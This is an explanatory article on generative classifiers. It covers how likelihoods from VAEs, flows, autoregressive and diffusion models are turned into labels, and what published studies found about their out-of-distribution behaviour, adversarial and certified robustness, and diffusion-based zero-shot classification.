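# Generative models as classifiers, and what their likelihoods show about learned concepts

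## What is a generative classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are discriminative, meaning they learn from labelled examples how probable each label y is for a given input x, written p(y|x). A generative classifier instead uses a generative model, the kind that can produce new images or text, to learn how probable each input is within a class, written p(x|y). To label a photograph, it computes how probable that exact photograph would be as a picture of a cat, then as a picture of a dog, and so on for each label, and compares the results. The probability that a model assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood. For continuous data, the likelihood is a probability density, which can be larger than 1.

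In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trace the idea back to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. It fell out of favour in the deep learning era, partly because nobody had good models of p(x|y) for data as complicated as photographs. Modern image and text generators provide such models, and researchers have returned to the method for more than its accuracy. A model that can draw a cat has presumably learned more about cats than a model that can only tell them from dogs, so its likelihoods might be a more trustworthy sign of what it has learned than the outputs of a discriminative classifier.

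### From likelihoods to labels

The step from p(x|y) to a label is Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the prior, meaning how common the label is before anyone looks at the input, and p(y|x) is the posterior, the probability of the label once the input is known. The denominator p(x) is the overall probability of the input, which one gets by summing p(x|y) p(y) over all the labels. It is the same number whichever label is under consideration, so it cannot change which label comes out on top, and the classifier can drop it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the order alone. That gives the decision rule:

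predicted label = argmax over y of [ log p(x|y) + log p(y) ]

where "argmax over y" means the label that makes the bracket largest. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, state the rule in this form and add that in practice people often ignore the prior, on the assumption that all classes are equally common. Where that assumption is a bad one, the share of each class in the training data is the usual estimate.

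Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) shows why no other rule makes fewer mistakes. A classifier assigns a label y to each input x, and its chance of being right is the total of p(x, y) over all inputs, using the label it assigned to each. This total is largest when the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x, y) for every input. Since p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), and p(x) is the same for every label, that label also has the largest posterior. This result assumes the classifier uses the true probabilities, so one with a poor model of p(x|y) can follow the rule and still do badly.

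For example, suppose we use a single measurement x to tell cats from dogs. Cats follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, dogs follow one with mean +1 and variance 1, and the two animals are equally common. The log density at x is −(x − 1)²/2 − 0.92 for dogs and −(x + 1)²/2 − 0.92 for cats, so the difference is 2x. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior for dog of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is an S-shaped logistic curve.

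| x | Log density, dog | Log density, cat | Posterior for dog | Log density overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.42 | −1.42 | 0.50 | −1.42 |
| 0.5 | −1.04 | −2.04 | 0.73 | −1.42 |
| 3 | −2.92 | −8.92 | 0.998 | −3.61 |
| 10 | −41.42 | −61.42 | 0.999999998 | −42.11 |

At x = 0.5, the classifier labels the animal a dog, with a probability of 0.73. The prior matters at middling values like this one. If cats were nine times as common as dogs, the probability of dog would drop to 0.23, and the decision boundary would move from 0 to about 1.1. Even with equal priors and perfect knowledge of both distributions, the classifier mislabels about 16% of the animals because the two bell curves overlap.

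### What the posterior leaves out

In the last row of the table, x = 10 and the posterior for dog is almost 1. Yet the log density for dogs there is about −41, compared with −1.42 for an average dog. The measurement is nine standard deviations above the dog mean, and only about one dog in 10^19 would measure that high or higher. The posterior is nearly 1 only because the density for cats is lower still, by a factor of e^20. The animal is probably something else, such as a horse.

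Bayes' rule loses this information when it divides by p(x). The posterior depends only on the relative sizes of the class likelihoods, so scaling them all equally doesn't change it. The posterior also doesn't determine what cats and dogs look like. If the cats are centered at −2 and the dogs at +2, both with a variance of 2, the posterior is the same logistic curve at every value of x, although the animals are quite different. A discriminative classifier could learn that curve perfectly and still contain no information that distinguishes the two situations.

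Bishop makes a similar point in his textbook with a class whose density has two humps. The hump far from the other class has no effect on the posterior. He treats this as an argument for the discriminative approach, because if all one wants is a decision, modeling structure that doesn't affect it wastes data and computation. But he also notes that p(x) can be used to flag inputs of low probability, for which the predictions may be poor.

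A threshold on the posterior does not provide the same warning. Under this rule, which the textbook calls the reject option, the classifier declines to answer whenever its largest posterior is below the threshold. This detects ambiguity between the known classes, not unfamiliar inputs. In the cat and dog example, it rejects animals near x = 0, which are hard to classify, but accepts the one at x = 10. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) mentions the limiting case, where a model gives an input a probability of exactly zero and the posterior is undefined because computing it would mean dividing by zero. Normal distributions never reach zero, so the posterior in the example is always defined, even for inputs far from both classes.

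So the likelihood seems to carry information that the posterior throws away, but this may not hold for a trained network. In the example, we assumed that the two distributions were correct even as far out as x = 10. A neural network has to learn its densities from data, and it has little or no data from the far regions where a warning would be useful. Deep generative models have given higher likelihood to some kinds of unfamiliar image than to the kind they trained on.

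In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared logistic regression, which fits the posterior directly, with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent of one another within each class. With plenty of training data, logistic regression had the lower error. Naive Bayes could approach its own, higher limiting error with much less data, so it was often more accurate when the training set was small. This result concerns two simple models and may not hold for large neural networks, but it is a good reason to doubt that either approach is always better.

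### Where the likelihoods come from

Real images do not follow bell curves, and how well a generative classifier works on them depends on the quality of its model of p(x|y). Most of these classifiers use one of four families of model. Each family assigns a likelihood p(x) to an input, and can model p(x|y) if one adds the label as an input or trains a separate copy for each class.

Variational autoencoders suppose that a short hidden code z lies behind every input. A decoder network turns codes into inputs, and the likelihood of x is an average of p(x|z) over all possible codes, which is too large a calculation to carry out. An encoder network therefore guesses which codes could have produced x, calling its guess q(z|x), and the model computes

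ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input, and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guessed codes stray from the codes the model expects in general. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, as the quantity is never above the true log-likelihood. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive the size of the shortfall: it equals the divergence between the encoder's guess and the true distribution of codes for that input.

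The shortfall can change which label the classifier picks. Suppose the true log-likelihood of a picture is −100 as a cat and −102 as a dog, and the ELBO falls short by 5 for cat and by 1 for dog. The bounds are then −105 and −103, so the classifier picks dog instead of cat. The bounds reliably rank the labels correctly only when the gaps are about the same size for each label.

Normalizing flows avoid the gap because their log-likelihood formula is exact. They turn simple random noise into data through a chain of invertible steps, so one can run any input backwards to the one noise value that produces it. The log-likelihood is the log density of that noise plus a correction for how much the steps stretch or squeeze space. Chen (2025) works through the formula in *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI*. The formula restricts the model's design, since every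 step has to be invertible and its stretching factor quick to compute.

Autoregressive models, the family that includes the GPT language models, also give exact values. They break an input into a sequence and predict each element from those before it, so the log-likelihood of the whole is a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂|x₁) + log p(x₃|x₁, x₂) + …

Li and colleagues turn an autoregressive model into a text classifier by placing a label token at the front of the sequence and running the model once per label. Many autoregressive image models first compress the picture into a few hundred discrete tokens, so they compute an exact likelihood for the token sequence rather than for the picture itself.

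Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to an image, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to predict that noise. With the right weighting, its prediction errors across all the noise levels add up to an ELBO, so the usual likelihood value is a bound, as with variational autoencoders. Lai and colleagues also describe a second method, which follows a smooth deterministic path from the image to pure noise and tracks how the density changes along it. This gives the exact log-likelihood of the model that the path defines, apart from numerical error in computing the path. Classifiers built on diffusion models generally use the noise predictions. According to Sudakov and colleagues, they typically need 100 to 250 runs of the network per likelihood estimate, while an autoregressive model with a fixed order needs one.

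Some generative models cannot be used as classifiers in this way. Generative adversarial networks, for example, learn to produce convincing images without defining a density, so there is no p(x|y) to put into Bayes' rule.

Raw log-likelihoods are awkward to compare, because they grow with the size of the input. Researchers usually report bits per dimension instead, a formula that *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) gives as

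bits per dimension = −log p(x) / (d log 2)

averaged over the data, where d is the number of values in the input and log 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. Lower means more likely. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each of them. A model that treated all 256 levels of a colour value as equally probable would need 8. The unit makes large differences look small. A gap of 0.01 bits per dimension on a CIFAR-10 image comes to about 31 bits in total, or a likelihood ratio of nearly 1.8 billion to one, which is plenty to settle a posterior.

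Pixel values are whole numbers, so a model that uses a continuous density can concentrate it on those numbers and reach arbitrarily high likelihoods, even on test images, without learning anything about pictures. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes the usual remedy of first adding the right amount of uniform noise to the pixels. The resulting score is closely related to the log-likelihood of a proper model of whole-number pixels.

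### Labelling an unfamiliar input, and noticing it

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. OOD inputs call for different responses depending on whether one of the model's labels is still correct. A pencil sketch of a dog is OOD for a model trained on photographs, but "dog" is still the right label. A photograph of a horse is OOD for a classifier of cats and dogs, and neither label is right.

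Classifying an OOD input correctly is therefore a separate skill from OOD detection, which means deciding whether an input is OOD. Accuracy measures only the first. Sudakov and colleagues trained a generative classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their largest model correctly classified 81.3% of ImageNet's validation images and 53.0% of the images in ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object. These accuracies don't measure whether the model's likelihoods marked the cartoons as unusual. The common measure for detection is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. RBC Borealis, a Canadian research institute, describes a family of closely related detection tasks, including outlier detection, which means finding rare cases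 in unlabelled data without a clean set of normal examples.

The two skills can conflict. If the animal at x = 10 is an enormous dog, the confident label is correct, and a detector that rejects the input discards a correct answer. The detector is right to reject the input if the animal is a horse, because the label is then wrong.

### Three tests of a learned concept

The claim that a model has learned the concept of a dog is too vague to check unless we specify what a model with that concept would do.

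One sign that a model has learned a concept is that it keeps applying the right label when conditions change. Li and colleagues test this by measuring accuracy on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Hospitals differ in how they stain slides and collect samples, but tumours are the same everywhere, so a model that has learned what a tumour looks like should still label the new images correctly.

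It would also base its answers on the right features. A core feature defines the class, while a spurious feature is only correlated with it in the training data. The standard example is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. Very few of the blond people in it are men, so a model can do well by using a shortcut, treating "man" as evidence of "not blond". Overall accuracy hides the shortcut, so researchers group the data by label and spurious feature and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Here that group is probably the blond men. Testing under changed conditions is not enough to detect a shortcut, because the shortcut may still work after the change. For example, new portraits with different lighting but the same shortage of blond men would not expose it.

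Finally, it would detect when none of its concepts applies. The posterior must add up to 1 over the known labels, so a classifier of cats and dogs that is given a horse has to divide the probability between "cat" and "dog". A discriminative classifier can at best split it evenly, which indicates low confidence but looks the same as its response to a blurry cat. In a generative classifier, p(x|cat) and p(x|dog) can both be tiny, because they don't have to add up to 1.

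## What did analysis by synthesis achieve, and does it resist adversarial inputs?

Analysis by synthesis is the idea that recognising something means working out what could have produced it. In the 1860s, the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception rests on unconscious inference, in which people see whatever objects would normally cause their sensations. Around 1960, Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens proposed a speech recogniser that would generate candidate sounds and compare them with the incoming signal. In *Vision as Bayesian Inference* (2006), Alan Yuille and Daniel Kersten described a similar process for vision, in which simple cues such as edges suggest what might be in a scene and a generative model checks each suggestion against the image.

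A generative classifier carries out the checking step, since p(x|cat) measures how well "cat" accounts for every pixel. This gives some reason to hope that small changes to an image would not fool it. Discriminative networks are easy to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a model mislabel them. If an invisible change turns the label from "cat" to "dog", the label must have depended on something other than what people mean by a cat. So robustness to such changes is evidence about which features a model uses.

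### One generative model per digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, built a classifier of this kind for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels. They trained ten variational autoencoders, each on the images of a single digit. The classifier, which they named ABS for analysis by synthesis, handles a new image as follows:

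1. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes z and keeps the one with the best score.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It compares the ten final scores and picks the digit with the highest.

The score is a slightly simplified ELBO:

score = −‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − KL + constant

Here x is the input, G(z) is the image the decoder produces from the code z, and σ is a constant. As in any ELBO, a poor match and an unusual code both lower the score, so a very odd "7" has to match the input better than an ordinary one to get the same score.

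Variational autoencoders normally get their codes from the encoder, which is much faster than a search. But the encoder is a neural network that adversarial changes can fool. Given a slightly altered 7, it might return a poor code, and the model for 7 would get a low score even though its decoder could have reproduced the image well from a better code. With the search, the score depends on how well the decoder can reproduce the image.

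The search can also be used to estimate how much change the classifier can tolerate. Suppose the closest 7 that the model can generate is at a distance of 4 from the input, and the closest 1 is at a distance of 6. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the amount moved, so if we ignore the KL term, the label is safe up to half the difference between the distances, which is 1. With the KL term included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average safe distance of 0.69 on the test images, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with a similar guarantee. Their calculation assumes that the search finds the best possible code, which they considered nearly true because the space of codes is small and smooth.

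They also kept the posterior from being confident on inputs far from all the data. Before normalising the ten exponentiated scores, they added the same small constant to each. When all the likelihoods are tiny, the constant dominates and the posterior becomes nearly uniform.

To measure robustness, they limited how far an attack could alter each image, measured with three norms. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image, the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. They ran many attacks and counted a model as correct on an image only if every attack failed. The table shows the resulting accuracies. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

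| Model | Unaltered images | L2 up to 1.5 | L∞ up to 0.3 | L0 up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The best earlier defence was the adversarially trained network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. It was trained on images altered within an L∞ limit of 0.3 and did well against L∞ attacks of that size, but its accuracy fell to 0% on the L0 test. ABS was far more accurate under L2 and L0, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. However, its accuracy under L∞ was only 8%. One likely reason is that ABS compares images by L2 distance, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image an L2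 distance of 8.4. Rounding every pixel to black or white raised the L∞ accuracy of ABS to 77%, but rounding alone raised the ordinary network's from 0% to 64%. The 77% therefore depends heavily on MNIST pixels being nearly all black or white.

The table includes no version of ABS that kept the encoder, so the results don't separate the benefit of the search from that of the generative model. The search also makes gradients hard to compute, which hinders many attacks without making the model any better. Schott and colleagues tried to account for this by including attacks that need no gradients and one they designed for ABS.

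The altered images are perhaps better evidence about learned features. The smallest changes that fooled the ordinary network were almost invisible, while those that fooled ABS often produced something between two digits, which a person might also hesitate over. Schott and colleagues then started from random noise and adjusted it to raise a model's confidence in a chosen digit. Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network labelled the resulting unrecognisable images with over 90% confidence. ABS did not label images unlike its training data with such high confidence.

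### Images that make models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, tested whether people agree with these models about strange images. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image until one model was confident that it showed a 7 and not a 3, and another was confident that it showed a 3 and not a 7. At least one model must be wrong about any such image, and human judgments can show which.

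They did this for every pair of nine MNIST models, including ABS. Thirty people then looked at 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. When both models in a pair were discriminative, people usually saw no recognisable digit in the images. When one was generative, they almost always recognised the digit that the generative model had predicted. Over the whole set, ABS's outputs correlated best with the human ratings. Splitting a discriminative network into ten detectors, one per digit, did not produce the same advantage, so the use of ten networks does not explain it.

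On ordinary digits alone, though, discriminative models predicted the ratings better than ABS did. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

For photographs, Golan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and replaced ABS with a hybrid that learns both to predict labels and to model images. The hybrid agreed best with people overall, but its lead over adversarially trained discriminative networks disappeared on the controversial images alone. The one purely generative model, a simple density estimate on raw pixels, came second on digits but last on photographs. This suggests that a generative classifier agrees with people only if its model of the images is good enough.

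### Why photographs are harder

ABS reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues. *Image Decomposition and Classification through a Generative Model* (2019) describes another classifier built on a variational autoencoder. This classifier could recognise overlapping objects and new combinations of parts, but the paper also left CIFAR-10 for later work.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, investigated why success on digits does not carry over to natural images. They used normalizing flows, which give exact likelihoods, so a loose ELBO could not be the cause. A flow trained only to maximise likelihood classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images. A modified version that put more weight on the labels reached 84.0% on CIFAR-10, with slightly worse likelihoods.

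The label accounts for very little of an image's likelihood. At about 3.5 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes around 10,800 bits to describe. Knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to can save at most log₂ 10 bits on average, or about 3.3. The remaining bits describe the pose, background, lighting and texture. A model that ignores the label can therefore reach almost the same training loss, so training does little to teach it the difference between a cat and a dog.

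In principle, irrelevant detail should not affect the choice of label, because it contributes equally to p(x|cat) and p(x|dog) and cancels out. But it cancels only if the model handles the detail equally well under both labels. A lead of about 20 bits over each other label is enough for a posterior of 0.99999, so an error of 0.2% in the total can overturn even a confident answer if it affects one label and not the other. It is also hard to detect a wrong label from the likelihood, because likelihoods vary by far more than 20 bits between photographs. A photograph of a cat with the label "dog" therefore has an ordinary likelihood.

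To test whether detail was responsible, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 images. A flow trained on the new images still classified the digits with 98% accuracy. They then blended pairs of images from different classes. On plain MNIST, the blends were much less likely than real digits, as they should be. On CIFAR-10 itself, the blends were slightly more likely than the real images on average, and every blend passed a threshold meant to reject anything that was not a real image. The results for digits with CIFAR-10 backgrounds were similar to those for CIFAR-10, even though the digit classes were as distinct as before.

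This left the CIFAR-10 model open to attack. Fetaya and colleagues tried two attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the likelihood threshold. One succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and on no MNIST digits. The other succeeded on at most 6% of the CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look fairly safe.

They also proved that a good fit to the data cannot guarantee robustness. In their example, nearly all members of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball, with a few inside it. Class B lies mostly further out, with even fewer members inside the ball. A model that slightly underestimates how often A occurs inside the ball will label everything there as B. The error hardly affects the model's fit, because so few points are there. Yet almost every member of A is a tiny step from the ball. Taking that step raises the likelihood, so a detector that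 looks for low likelihoods would miss the altered input.

Better generative models did not by themselves make classifiers resist adversarial inputs. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a diffusion model and computed its likelihoods by following the smooth path from image to noise. The model classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost matching a comparable discriminative network at 95.42%. It also gave lower likelihoods to blends than to real images. But its accuracy on adversarial examples was 0%, whether attacks could change the image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5 or an L∞ distance of up to 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range.

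So the high likelihood of blends cannot be the whole reason for the lack of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that pixel distance may be a sensible measure of similarity for digits but a bad one for photographs. They also note that their model has as many hidden dimensions as the image has values, whereas ABS can represent an image only with a short code. The generative approach had no clear advantage on images with everyday damage such as blur and noise either. Their classifier scored 76.2% across all types of damage, against 74.4% for the discriminative network, but its advantage was confined to noise, which diffusion models learn to remove. Without the noisy images, it scored 75.7% against 80.2%.

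### The return with diffusion models

Results improved with diffusion classifiers, which pick the label under which the model best predicts the noise added to an image. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested one on 512 CIFAR-10 images, both alone and with a cleaning step that first makes small changes to the input to raise its overall likelihood. The last column of the table covers attacks that slightly warp the image.

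| Method | Unaltered images | L∞ up to 8/255 | L2 up to 0.5 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network (L∞) | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarially trained network (L2) | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Cleaning, then ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Cleaning, then diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

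The main result is the 75.7% in the last row, which beats the adversarially trained networks on the kind of test they were trained for. But cleaning followed by an ordinary discriminative network already gives 71.7%, so the diffusion classifier adds only 4 points. Without the cleaning step, the diffusion classifier gets 35.9%, which is much better than the 0% of Zimmermann and colleagues but only about half the score of the adversarially trained network.

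The warping results are impressive, but the diffusion classifier has the same accuracy with and without the attack, which may mean that the attack was too weak to expose the classifier's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would be 100% robust in the L∞ and L2 tests. However, their ideal model has the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images, so it effectively compares an altered image with a stored copy of the original. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the robustness of a model that has to generalise to new images.

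The two classifiers built on diffusion models differ widely in robustness, probably because the diffusion classifier (35.9%) averages its errors over many noisy copies of the image, while the exact-likelihood classifier (0%) follows a single path. If so, the robustness comes from the noise rather than from a more accurate likelihood.

### A guarantee, and what it covers

This averaging also allows a mathematical guarantee. Two nearly identical images have nearly identical sets of noisy copies, so the averages for the two cannot differ much, however erratic the network is. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that the posterior of a diffusion classifier can change by at most L times the L2 distance that the image moves, where L is a constant that depends on the noise levels and their weights. If the top label has probability p_A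 and the runner-up has p_B, then a change of size r can lower the first by at most Lr and raise the second by at most Lr. The label therefore cannot change while

r < (p_A − p_B) / (2L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. It comes to at most 0.39 for their classifier, and averaged only 0.156 in practice.

To get larger radii, they used randomized smoothing, a method that works with any classifier. It adds noise to the image thousands of times, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If p_A and p_B are now shares of the vote and the noise has standard deviation σ, the radius is

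R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the radius is about 0.58. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy copies, so they derived a new ELBO that lets a diffusion model classify them directly.

The next table gives certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least the one shown. DensePure is an earlier method that removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses a discriminative classifier.

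| L2 radius | CIFAR-10, diffusion classifier | CIFAR-10, DensePure | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% | 38.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% | 32.8% |

These results hold against any future attack within the radius, apart from a small chance of error because the vote is a sample. But they don't confirm the 75.7% from the earlier paper, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.74, well outside the radii in the table. The guarantee is also for a version of the classifier that needs at least a hundred million runs of the network per image on CIFAR-10. It shows that the correct labels are stable, but not that they rest on the features a person would use.

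### Have later tests upheld the gains?

Most of the re-testing has concerned diffusion purification, a related defence that adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, describe how its reported accuracy fell. The original paper reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks. Two later groups used more accurate gradients and got about 46%, and another got 16.8% after controlling for the randomness in the defence. A defence that uses random noise can look robust simply because the noise makes it hard for an attacker to find the right direction in which to change the image.

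Liu and Wei found that some of the robustness is real. When the noise is held fixed, the diffusion model maps an image and its altered versions to nearly the same output, shrinking the differences between them by a factor of about four. But its outputs were further from the original image than the altered versions had been, so it doesn't restore the original.

Two papers from 2026 add to the doubts about purification. *TARO* reports that the accuracy of two standard versions of it fell to 0.0% under an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes instead of staying within a fixed pixel distance of the original image. *AMRM-Pure* cites several studies finding that AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences.

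These results do not refute the diffusion classifier, which works differently. Its gradients vary much less from run to run, and Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that randomness was not protecting it. However, their cleaning step is a kind of purification, and it accounts for most of the L∞ result. They had enough memory to compute exact gradients only for a version with one cleaning step instead of five. That version scored 69.5% when attacked with exact gradients and 69.9% with approximate ones, which suggests that the approximation was adequate, but the full version was not tested with exact gradients.

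Independent testing is difficult because it takes so much computation. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) count adversarial robustness among the attractions of diffusion classifiers, but point out that running the model once per class limits full evaluation on datasets such as ImageNet. The classifier with the cleaning step is also ineligible for RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, because it uses both randomness and optimisation when classifying. RobustBench excludes defences that use either, since stronger attacks have so often broken them.

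Another way to study what a diffusion model has learned is to train a simple classifier on its internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that this approach gives good robustness without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they kept the noise fixed so that randomness could not inflate the measured robustness. The features withstood small input changes better than those of an ordinary discriminative network and depended less on pixel-level detail, but they still needed adversarial training to compete with the most robust networks.

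## How is a diffusion model turned into a classifier?

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture, with a caption as a hint. An accurate caption should improve the prediction, so one way to classify a picture is to try several captions and see which helps most. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, built a classifier on this idea, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, proposed nearly the same method that year. Neither group had to train the diffusion model any further. The version by Li and colleagues classifies an image x as follows:

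1. Pick a noise level t between 1 and 1,000, and draw random noise ε from a normal distribution, with one value for each value in the image.
2. Mix the two to get x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest.
3. For each label y, run the network on x_t with y as the hint. The network returns a guess at the noise, ε_θ(x_t, y), and the denoising error is ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖².
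4. Repeat this many times, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

They applied the method to two models. Stable Diffusion takes text, so each label becomes a caption such as "a photo of a Samoyed". This makes the classifier zero-shot, meaning it needs no labelled examples of the task. The Diffusion Transformer, or DiT, learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs and takes a class number. Both models work on a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion turns a 512 × 512-pixel image into 16,384 numbers, and x in the formulas stands for those numbers, not the pixels.

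With a text-to-image model, the score measures how well the whole caption fits the image, so the words around the label can affect accuracy. Clark and Jaini tried four caption templates on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and accuracy varied by at most 1.5 points. *Just Leaf It* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger drop with a faster variant of the method. Changing "a photo of a" to "a bad photo of a" lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 64.9% to 59.9%.

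### From the ELBO to the denoising error

A diffusion model generates an image in, say, 1,000 small steps, each of which removes a little noise. The ELBO measures how closely the model's steps match the ideal ones, which someone could take only if they already knew the clean image. Both kinds of step are normal distributions. If two normal distributions have the same variance, the divergence between them is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Here the means differ only because the network's guess at the noise is imperfect, so each step contributes a multiple of a denoising error:

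ELBO = −E_ε[ Σ w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖² ] + E_ε[ log p(x|x₁, y) ] + C

The sum runs over t from 2 to 1,000, and w_t is the weight of each step. The second term covers the final step, from a barely noisy image to the clean one, and C is the same for every label. Li and colleagues dropped the second term because it is typically small next to the other 999. They also set every weight to 1 and replaced the sum over noise levels with an average, which leaves

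log p(x|y) ≈ −E_{t,ε}[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖² ] + constant

The minus sign in the approximation matters because a low error means a high likelihood. Li and colleagues left it out when they returned to the method in their 2025 paper on shortcuts, although their text still describes picking the label with the lowest error. Anyone who followed the printed formula literally would pick the label with the highest error.

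Setting the weights to 1 changes the score considerably. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (Shi and Titsias, 2025) gives the proper weights for a model with infinitely many steps. The weight at each noise level is half the rate at which the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t), falls as t increases. On one common noise schedule, this weight is dozens of times higher for an almost clean image than for one halfway through the process. The true ELBO therefore depends heavily on how well the model predicts the finest detail, much more than the equally weighted error does. Most developers also train their models with equal weights, because Jonathan Ho and colleagues found in 2020 that this gives better-looking images.

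### The same noise for every label

The denoising error depends much more on the noise than on the label. Suppose we have a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, and want to tell it from a Samoyed, another white dog. The errors in this table are invented:

| Noise sample | "Great Pyrenees" | "Samoyed" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.004 |
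| 3 | 0.518 | 0.520 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.003 |

The errors range from about 0.3 to 0.5, but the difference between the two labels' errors hardly varies, and the correct label has the lower error every time. If we had tested "Great Pyrenees" only on sample 3 and "Samoyed" only on sample 2, "Samoyed" would have had the lower error by 0.209, about 70 times the real gap. Averaging over more samples would eventually fix this, but with separate noise for each label, it would take about 22,000 samples per label to measure the gap as precisely as with one shared sample. This is because the errors for each label have a standard deviation of about 0.106, while the differences have a standard deviation of 0.001.

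Real errors are less regular, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran this comparison on a photograph of a Great Pyrenees with four noise samples. They report that even thousands of samples are too few to tell classes apart reliably unless the classes share the same noise. Clark and Jaini found that sharing the noise cut the number of samples needed on CIFAR-100 by a factor of roughly 100 with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model.

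### Choosing and weighting the noise levels

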